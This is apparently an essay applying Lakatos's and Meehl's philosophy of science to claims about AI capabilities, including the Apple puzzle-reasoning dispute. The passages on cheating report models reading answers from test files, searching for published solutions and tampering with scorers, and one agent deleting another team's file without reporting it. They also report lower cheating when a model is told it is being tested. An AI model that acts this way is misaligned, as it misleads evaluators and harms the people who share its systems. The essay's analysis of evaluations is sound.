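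Treating models and people equally also limits what can count as contamination. Children prepare for exams by practising similar problems, and we call this learning. A sceptic who accepts that cannot dismiss a model's success as contamination just because the model has seen problems of the same type. If any resemblance to the training data were enough, almost no success could count, and the claim that the model cannot do word problems would be as empty as a conjecture that covers only the polyhedra that satisfy it.

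Cheating is another reason to exclude a success. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines a reward hack as behaviour that satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The UK AI Security Institute found such behaviour in all of its capability evaluations, and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment.

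Cheating can inflate scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so about 37 percent of the passes involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from a file in the testing system.

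NIST's standard supports Kouremetis on this exclusion, because a real target would not have a published solution to the exact problem. The exclusion might still seem unfair, since the basic prompt did not include the instruction against searching and a human security expert would use the internet. When the prompt listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more.

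A model that passes a test by cheating may still be able to do the task without cheating, just as a student who copies an answer may have been able to work it out. To find out, testers should remove the shortcut and run the test again. But like a refusal, the original run still counts as a failure for a customer who needed the work done.

A model can also use an unexpected method without cheating. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string, and each task has rules and an intended route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so in 14.1 percent of runs. Some of the behaviour broke explicit rules, while some consisted of shortcuts or workarounds. A model that breaks into the testing system has not shown that it can solve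 the intended problem, but it may have shown that it can break into systems. A sceptic who says that it "didn't really hack anything" because it took the wrong route is narrowing the definition of hacking to exclude a counterexample.

Cheating can also be hard to identify. NIST found it in only 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but acknowledged that its review may have missed cases. That figure is not directly comparable with Kouremetis's, because it is a share of all logs rather than of passes. Efroni notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and addresses this by planting shortcuts that leave detectable evidence when a model uses them. Such evidence is good independent support for excluding a particular run, but the other runs may still have involved cheating, because a model may find a shortcut that nobody planted.

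### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

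| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 4.1 and 62.8 percent is far too large for that.

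These figures do not show what share of a model's successes on other tests to exclude. Gray Swan's measurements include harmful behaviour by agents that completed their tasks. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This run supports the claim that the agent can free up space, but not the claim that it can look after a shared system.

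An average cheating rate, like an average success rate, can hide large differences between tasks. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 8 percent, but a sceptic has reason to distrust its successes only on those two kinds of task and to accept the rest. A high average is therefore a good reason to inspect a model's successes, but excluding a particular success requires evidence about that run or that kind of task.

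A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. On a broader set of environments, peralice reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models tied at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test. A company that advertises a low cheating rate should therefore state which scenarios the testers used and what they told the model.

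## Progressive and degenerating ways of defending a claim

The tests for an exclusion deal with one failure at a time. A developer may pass them five times, with some evidence for each excuse, and a customer may still suspect that something is wrong with the claim. Lakatos took up this problem a few years after *Proofs and Refutations*. He argued that we can't call a single theory scientific or unscientific, and should instead look at a series of theories, each replacing the last, and ask whether the changes produce new knowledge or merely remove contradictions.

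### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos described an imaginary planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. The astronomers keep the theory and suppose that a small, unknown planet is pulling on the first one. They work out the unknown planet's orbit and build a bigger telescope to look for it. If they don't find it, they suppose that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and send a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, they may decide that the theory behind its instruments is wrong.

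Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are the hard core of this research programme, the central commitments that its members keep. The assumptions about planets, dust and instruments are its protective belt. Each failed prediction refutes the combination of core and belt, as Duhem said, but the astronomers change only the belt.

Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a plan for developing the belt, and a good plan sets out changes before any failures occur. Newton began with a fixed sun and a single planet, which he treated as a point. He knew this was false, because by his own third law the planet must also pull on the sun. So he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the sun and planets a size, worked on how they spin and wobble, and finally let the planets pull on one another. Lakatos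 points out that Newton did not make the early changes in response to observations. Newton must have known from the start that his first versions were wrong, and roughly how to correct them.

A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something that the old one did not. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of the new predictions. Lakatos asked for theoretical progress at every step but for confirmation only now and then, which gives people time to work on an idea before its predictions are confirmed. A series of changes that falls short of this is degenerating. The imaginary astronomers meet the standard if some of their searches succeed, because each excuse gives them a new place to look. An astronomer who said that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen would not meet it, because listing exceptions removes the contradictions only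 by making the theory predict less.

Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. These predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure only after it happened. Lakatos was not a neutral judge, since he had spent more than three years as a prisoner of Hungary's communist government and wanted a standard that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific.

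### Neptune, Vulcan and chlorine

When astronomers blamed the odd motion of Uranus on an unseen planet, they kept Newton's laws and changed the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around them. The revision was theoretically progressive because it added a testable prediction, that a planet would be found in a particular part of the sky. The discovery of Neptune made it empirically progressive too, and a result that had counted against Newton's theory became some of the best evidence for it.

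Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan looked just as good when he made it. A planet inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the face of the sun, and astronomers should be able to see it during a total eclipse. These were new predictions, so the proposal was theoretically progressive and not ad hoc. But Le Verrier predicted a possible crossing for March 1877, and the astronomers who watched for it saw nothing. Astronomers needed telescope observations to tell the good rescue from the bad one, because comparing the two proposals could not have shown the difference.

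Newton's programme as a whole still had value after astronomers failed to find Vulcan. They kept it for decades while Mercury's orbit remained unexplained, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

Prout's hypothesis took much longer to rescue. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atoms of every element are made of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights, in units of hydrogen, must be whole numbers. He knew that many measured weights were not whole numbers, and he blamed impure samples. His followers tried to purify the elements and repeatedly showed that earlier purification methods had been inadequate. But however carefully chemists purified chlorine, its atomic weight came out at about 35.5. In 1860 Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Jean de Marignac replied at once that Stas's experiments might be exact and the methods available to chemists still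 imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes supported the idea that some atomic weights were only averages, but his theories about how to separate the components turned out to be false.

Crookes was right that the measured weights were averages. Stas had measured correctly but blamed the wrong assumption. The false one was chemists' assumption that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Rutherford and his colleagues developed the idea that atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so their average weight is about 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

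Lakatos is a little generous in saying that Prout's theory prevailed. The weights of individual atoms are close to whole numbers but not exactly whole, and most atoms also contain neutrons, which are not hydrogen atoms. Prout's defenders also did not find the answer themselves. Lakatos describes it as a side result of work in a distant research programme.

The case is also unusual. The psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), calls the history of Prout's hypothesis "dramatic because atypical". Like the failures people post online, it became famous because of how it turned out. Ideas that stayed refuted make duller stories, so a reader of the philosophical literature could easily overestimate how often a refuted idea recovers.

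### How a theory earns a defence

Meehl thought that defending a theory as patiently as Prout's followers did is rational only if the theory already has "money in the bank", a principle quoted in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on his 1990 paper of the same name. A theory gets this credit by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. Correctly forecasting that it will rain in April gives a theory almost no credit, but correctly forecasting the five days on which it will rain gives it a good deal, and correctly forecasting the amount on each day gives it more.

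A precise prediction can earn credit even when it narrowly fails. In the notes' example, a quantity can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts only that it will be above 0, another predicts that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3, and the measured value is 0.4. The vague prediction is correct, but it allowed half of the possible range. The precise one allowed only a tenth of the range and missed by a twentieth of it, so on Meehl's view the precise theory deserves more attention.

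Vague predictions are especially easy to get right where most things are related to one another. Meehl describes a personality questionnaire on which men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of 550 items, although its designers had chosen fewer than a tenth of the items with masculinity and femininity in mind. Someone who predicted a difference on a random item, even for a silly reason, would have been right 92 percent of the time. AI benchmarks present a similar problem, because newer models tend to do better than older ones on most of them. If a developer blames a failure in geometry on a lack of geometry in the training data, and the next model does better at geometry, the improvement is very weak evidence for that explanation. A correct prediction that extra geometry examples would raise the geometry score by about 20 points and leave the algebra score unchanged would be stronger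 evidence.

Meehl also lists the places where a defender can put the blame. They can refuse to accept the reported result, doubt the instruments, say that something else interfered, or change a supporting theory. As a last resort they can give up an outer part of the theory itself. He offers no rule for choosing among these, but following Lakatos, he treats three kinds of change as ad hoc:

- changes that predict nothing new
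- changes whose new predictions fail
- changes that have no connection with the theory's central ideas

This meaning of "ad hoc" is broader than the usual one, which covers only changes that predict nothing new. By Meehl's standard, the Vulcan hypothesis became ad hoc once searches for the planet had failed.

He also warns against gerrymandering the assumptions. If a developer blames a model's failures on long prompts, that explanation must not imply that the model should also have failed on the long prompts where it succeeded.

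*The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes Meehl's own statement of the principle, which bases the right to defend a theory on its "strong successes". New ideas have had no time to succeed, and Prout's had little success behind it in 1815, yet Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently. The two positions are compatible if Lakatos's is about which ideas a scientist may work on and Meehl's is about which ideas others should rely on. A chemist could reasonably spend years on Prout's idea before it had any successes, but had no right to expect other chemists to rely on it. Past success also justifies only a limited defence. Newton's theory had a stronger record than any other theory in history, which was a good reason to look for Vulcan but not to believe in it after the searches failed.

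### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and chief critic, objected that the standard rules out nothing unless it includes a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its defenders can always ask for more time. But any limit will sometimes lead scientists to abandon a programme just before it recovers, and Lakatos had criticised Popper for rejecting good theories too soon.

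A recovery can take centuries. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. A limit of 250 years would have been too short for this problem. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before 1838 because of its other successes, so the example is a stronger argument against setting a deadline for each anomaly than against setting one for a whole programme.

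Lakatos replied that his standard is for appraising programmes, not for telling scientists what to do. He allowed people to keep working on a degenerating programme if they admit that its predictions have failed or that it makes none. Feyerabend thought this conceded his point, because a standard that can condemn a programme but never forbid work on it is hard to distinguish from anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, and considers the problem still open.

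Rubin (2025) describes the drawbacks of each approach in psychology, where other researchers have repeated many experiments without getting the original results. Unlike Popper's approach, Lakatos's doesn't allow theories to be logically refuted. Rubin also thinks that following Popper may be part of the reason these failed replications feel like a crisis.

Feyerabend's objection matters less to people who have to decide by a deadline. A school choosing software for September can decline to rely on a claim without predicting that later evidence will never support it. Researchers trying to improve the software can keep going, because they are deciding how to spend their own time.

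Meehl would respond that nobody should have expected strict rules. In *Cliometric Metatheory* he describes scientific method as mostly guidelines and rules of thumb, whose relation to success is probabilistic. He proposes that researchers randomly sample episodes from the history of science and use statistics to find which features of a theory correlate with later success. Such a study could show how often degenerating programmes recover and how long recovery takes, whereas Feyerabend and Lakatos both argue from cases they chose themselves.

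### Novelty, hindsight and stagnation

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if it was about something that people didn't already know or expect. That definition would give Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Elie Zahar therefore proposed that a known fact can also count, provided that rival programmes do not predict it and that nobody designed the core of the programme to explain it. Einstein had developed general relativity to solve other problems, and it also gave the correct orbit for Mercury.

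Zahar's amendment looks like an improvement, but it makes the value of evidence depend on how somebody arrived at a theory, which can be hard to find out. This is a practical problem with AI systems. If a developer trains a new model on the questions that the old one got wrong, the new model's right answers to those questions are no more novel than a theory's agreement with the facts it was built to fit. Its right answers to new questions of the same kind could be novel. A critic who cannot see the training data cannot tell whether a question is new to the model, unless someone wrote it after the training finished.

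Another complaint is that Lakatos's verdicts come too late. He admits that experiments often look decisive only decades afterwards. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his two-slit experiment showed light to be a wave, but other physicists accepted this only after Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed the wave theory much further. Early verdicts can also be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, since the high scorers were the children and grandchildren of the low scorers.

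Only part of the assessment requires hindsight, though. Anyone can check whether an excuse predicts anything new as soon as it is offered. If it does, testing the prediction takes time. The Copernicans had to wait for better telescopes, but testing a language model on a hundred new questions may take an afternoon.

Branahl has proposed a third category, stagnation. Lakatos has only two, and he counts any programme that isn't progressive as degenerating. This groups people who have temporarily run out of ideas with people who invent an excuse for every failure. Prout's hypothesis was arguably stagnant at the end of the nineteenth century, when its defenders had stopped making progress but had a definite idea of what was missing. Meehl describes a similar pattern in psychology in a different 1990 paper from his account of money in the bank. Some theories attract great enthusiasm, then produce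 mixed results and acquire ad hoc amendments, until researchers lose interest without having refuted them (Meehl, 1990).

The extra category, "stagnant", makes the description more accurate, but a defender could also use it to avoid the harsher label "degenerating". Someone has to decide how long a programme can go without a new prediction before "stagnant" no longer fits. The label seems fair when defenders openly list their unexplained failures, but not when they explain each one away.

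### Whether AI claims form research programmes

A claim that one model can do word problems is not a research programme. It has no positive heuristic, and there is no reason to protect it from refutation, because testers can measure the model's success rate. Lakatos also wrote in 1968 that nobody should eliminate a theory without accepting a better one. Whether or not that rule suits physics, it would be strange here, because a school can stop believing that a model does word problems reliably without having a theory of why it fails.

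A commitment behind many such claims may be the core of a research programme. Some researchers think that larger networks with more training will acquire most of the abilities that current ones lack. Others think that systems trained on text can only imitate understanding. Neither view alone predicts the result of a particular test. The optimists also need a belt of assumptions about training data, methods and tools, and the sceptics need one about memorised answers and shortcuts. Each side can revise these assumptions after a surprising result, and the same standard applies to both.

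Claims about a programme are easy to confuse with claims about a particular model. Suppose a model fails at geometry and its developer releases a new one that succeeds. This is evidence for the programme, since the developer's approach has produced a system that can do geometry, but it isn't evidence that the old model could. An optimist may therefore have been right about the programme but wrong about every model on sale at the time, and a sceptic the reverse.

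Doerig, Sommers, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) assessed neuroconnectionism in this way in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. Neuroconnectionism is their name for the use of artificial neural networks to model behaviour and brain activity. Supporters had called such networks the best available models of how the brain processes information, while critics pointed to basic cognitive functions that the networks did not reproduce. Doerig and colleagues argue that the debate should not focus on the successes and failures of a few current networks. They treat networks as a language for stating theories of the brain. The decision to use that language belongs to the programme's core, even though a particular network can be wrong. They review how researchers have responded to challenges over time and conclude that the programme is highly progressive.

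One such revision added sideways and backward connections, which the brain's visual system has, to image-recognition networks. Many early networks passed signals only forwards. Researchers compared the revised networks with recordings of how brain activity changes in the fraction of a second after a person sees a picture. The revision was theoretically progressive because it had consequences for timing that a purely forward network did not have.

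The overall verdict is less secure than the example. Doerig and colleagues work in the programme they are judging, and they judge it by whether it produces new insights, a looser standard than confirmed predictions. Meehl's point about easily confirmed predictions is also relevant, because two systems that both respond to images will resemble each other in many ways, so some agreement between a network and a brain is unsurprising. Doerig and colleagues' conclusion is about whether networks help to explain brains, so it does not settle whether any network can do a given task.

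### Judging a series of excuses

Lakatos's two kinds of progress are still useful for a claim about a single model, even though such a claim is not a programme. Somebody who faces a series of excuses can go through them as follows:

1. Write down the claim as it stood before the first failure.
2. For each excuse, write down what it predicts that the earlier version of the claim did not, and how precise the prediction is. If there is nothing to write, the excuse is ad hoc.
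3. Test the predictions on new cases and record every result.
4. Check that the excuse doesn't undermine the model's earlier successes, and note what the claim no longer covers.
5. Look at the excuses in order, and decide how long to wait for the next one.

Suppose a developer claims that a model solves at least 90 percent of school word problems on the first try. A school tests the model four times and gets a disappointing result each time. For the fourth test, the school repeats its earlier test on money problems with new questions, and the model again scores 65 out of 100.

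| Score to explain | Excuse | New prediction | Result on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | The prompt told the model to leave out its working | At least 90 of 100 with working, about 60 without | 91 with working, 62 without |
| 74 of 100 from a second textbook | Unnecessary numbers mislead the model | About 90 of 100 without such numbers, far fewer with them | 92 without, 51 with |
| 65 of 100 on money problems | The model has trouble with decimals | Many errors on lengths with decimals, few on sums in whole pounds | 93 of 100 right on lengths, 66 of 100 on whole pounds |
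| 65 of 100 on money problems again | Money problems are not real word problems | None | Nothing to test |

The excuse about the prompt is progressive. If the working made no difference and the model's true rate was still 60 percent, the chance of 91 or more right answers would be less than one in a billion. By Strevens's formula, the failure lowered confidence in the claim, but separate evidence now shows the prompt was unfair, so confidence can return to its earlier level.

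The excuse about unnecessary numbers is also progressive, and it explains the size of the failure. If 44 of the 100 problems in the second textbook contain such numbers, success rates of 51 percent on those and 92 percent on the rest would give about 74 right answers, which is what the school found. But this excuse narrows the claim, which no longer covers those 44 problems.

The explanation about decimals is like Vulcan. It was reasonable to propose, but both of its definite predictions failed. The two earlier successes are a good reason to let the developer look for another explanation, but in the meantime the poor score on money problems counts against the claim.

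Saying that money problems aren't real problems is monster-barring, and it predicts nothing. The developer would have done better to admit that the model fails about a third of money problems for unknown reasons. Lakatos allowed scientists to leave a failure unexplained as long as they kept treating it as a real problem.

The first two of the four excuses succeeded and the last two did not, so the series was progressive at first and has since begun to degenerate. The school can rely on the model for problems that don't involve money or include unnecessary numbers, if it lets the model write out its working. If the developer has a new explanation for the money problems, the school can test it, but it should choose its software for September based on the results it has by then.

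## A dispute examined: puzzles and reasoning models

In the imaginary example of the school and its developer, test results clearly separated the good excuses from the bad ones. That is harder in real disputes. One began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that the leading "reasoning models" of the time failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics soon argued that the puzzles were at fault.

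A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied what the extra working achieves. They suspected that contamination made mathematics benchmarks a poor guide. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the newer one. The team therefore used puzzles, which it could make gradually harder without changing the rules.

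### What the team measured

There were four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand on either side of an empty square and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one another. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
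- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, without tools. It had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list, so one illegal move meant failure.

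On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. Above a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), but at only 4 checkers of each colour in the checkers puzzle (24 moves) and 3 actor-agent pairs in the river-crossing puzzle (11 crossings).

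The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, then less as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well short of their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure in the prompt for two of the puzzles. The models collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before, which surprised the team because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. But only the Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence about following instructions, because that procedure determines every move. The procedure for Checker Jumping tells the player to try possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

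### From the scores to an "illusion"

The measurements support the narrow claim that these models could not list the moves for these puzzles unaided above certain sizes. The title suggests that the models' thinking is an illusion. In the more cautious conclusion, the team writes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The team also acknowledges that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

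The public discussion was less careful. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes critics of AI who took the results as conclusive proof that the models cannot reason. A Guardian headline referred to "puzzles a child can do". Shojaee's team had not tested children or adults on the puzzles, and a child who can solve the Tower of Hanoi with real disks might not write out 255 moves without a mistake. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study looked like a more thorough version of the trick questions people use to embarrass language models. That is a little unfair, since the puzzles have openly stated rules and contain no trick.

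### A reply that began as a joke

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 10, 2025), Lawsen argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiments, and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder's *AI response paper was just a joke*, Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen explains that readers could not recognise the satire because, as a researcher had pointed out, real conference submissions are often about as good.

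In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used this history to dismiss the reply as an "error-ridden joke". The reply did contain errors, but an objection can be correct whatever its author intended, and anyone can check the objections in this reply.

### Answers too long to write

One objection is that the models didn't have room to write out the longer solutions. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, over the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed Claude and DeepSeek. A failure with 13 or more disks is therefore no evidence about reasoning. The team has since removed all sizes above 12 disks from its paper.

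This does not explain the collapse at 8 disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. An early version of the reply seemed to explain it by assuming that a model would write out the whole list again at every step. That would have exhausted the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation and then proposed that the models stop early because they misjudge their own limits.

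The evidence for the new explanation was an answer posted on Twitter in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." So at least one model sometimes stopped short. But with 8 disks, the models in the original study typically made their first error around move 40 or 50, and misjudging a limit does not explain those errors.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model failed consistently from about 8 disks. Ten trials are not many, but a model that could solve half of such puzzles would fail all ten less than once in a thousand times. Asking for fewer moves at a time did not restore success at that size, at least for this model. When two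 copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule.

### Crossings that nobody could make

The objection to River Crossing is that some of the puzzles had no solution. The original study used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. This was mathematically established before the study, so the objection has the strongest possible independent support. Failing an impossible puzzle should not lower anyone's confidence in a model. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these puzzles, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi to avoid such problems.

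Unsolvable puzzles do not explain the collapse at three pairs, because three pairs can cross in a two-person boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong on that puzzle by about the fourth of the 11 crossings.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, it had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, so the earlier models' failure at three pairs did not reflect a limit on all reasoning models. Gemini also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but this is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent, which removes the puzzle's main difficulty. Shojaee's team was right that a bigger boat makes it a different puzzle. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three, which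 is too small for this routine.

The 100-pair result does show that the model could follow a simple routine for almost 200 steps, so the length of the answer alone cannot have caused its failures at the Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen also complained that the instructions for Blocks World called for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a solution of any length, although the simulator accepted longer ones too. The revised paper's prompt no longer includes that instruction. The complaint is reasonable, but Lawsen did not test whether the wording had affected the scores.

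### A program instead of a list

Lawsen then asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, rather than the full list, which would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

This result is evidence against the assumption that a model that cannot list the moves does not know how to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model may be repeating one. Even so, the model has a correct method available. This also makes the result of supplying the procedure less puzzling, because a model that already has the method gains little from being told it. Both results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the method.

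Whether this excuses the failure depends on the claim. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses software to a student who wants to use it in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and is testing understanding. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT let it run code. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise describes the collapse as an "agentic gap". As with long multiplication, failures without tools are out of scope for a claim about a system that has them, but they count against the claim that the model can follow a long procedure by itself.

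### Small errors in long answers

If the difficulty is in execution, the apparent collapse on a graph may only reflect a constant error rate. A model with a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each move would solve 73 percent of puzzles with 5 disks but only 8 percent with 8 disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

A constant error rate per move does not fit the results well, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had near-perfect accuracy with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. At a constant rate, a model that makes its first error by move 50 in half of its attempts would fail more than a third of the 31-move puzzles.

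Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors accumulate in the part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to use. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula becomes

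accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, using an invented value of 0.0001 for r and counting c in moves.

| Disks | Moves | Solved with a 1% error rate per move | Solved if errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 1% |

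Under this formula, a model can be almost perfect on short puzzles and still fail on long ones. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their Tower of Hanoi puzzle always had 10 disks, and they varied how many opening moves the model had to list. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the model a rule that determines each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in line with the formula.

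A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declining curves, so the fit alone is modest evidence. Stronger evidence came after the formula failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a single method, the formula fitted. Their theory also suggested that labelling each digit with its place would reduce errors in multiplication. With such labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. By Lakatos's standard, this explanation is progressive.

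Some critics had blamed the models' failures on the randomness in how they choose words. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and it collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks instead of 9. This result rules out the critics' explanation but not Raju and Netrapalli's, because the errors they describe arise before the model chooses a word and would remain without the randomness.

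Accumulated errors don't explain every failure. A mistake on the fourth river crossing comes too early for errors to have built up. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, and it is not obvious why two extra disks should make errors accumulate so much faster.

Both teams gave models a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models failed to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli took it as evidence that reasoning was not the problem, since following the procedure requires none. Like the dispute about "analogical reasoning", this one is partly about what "reasoning" includes. Researchers can still find out which part of the execution goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping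 and has them report the position after each move, which helps show whether a model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

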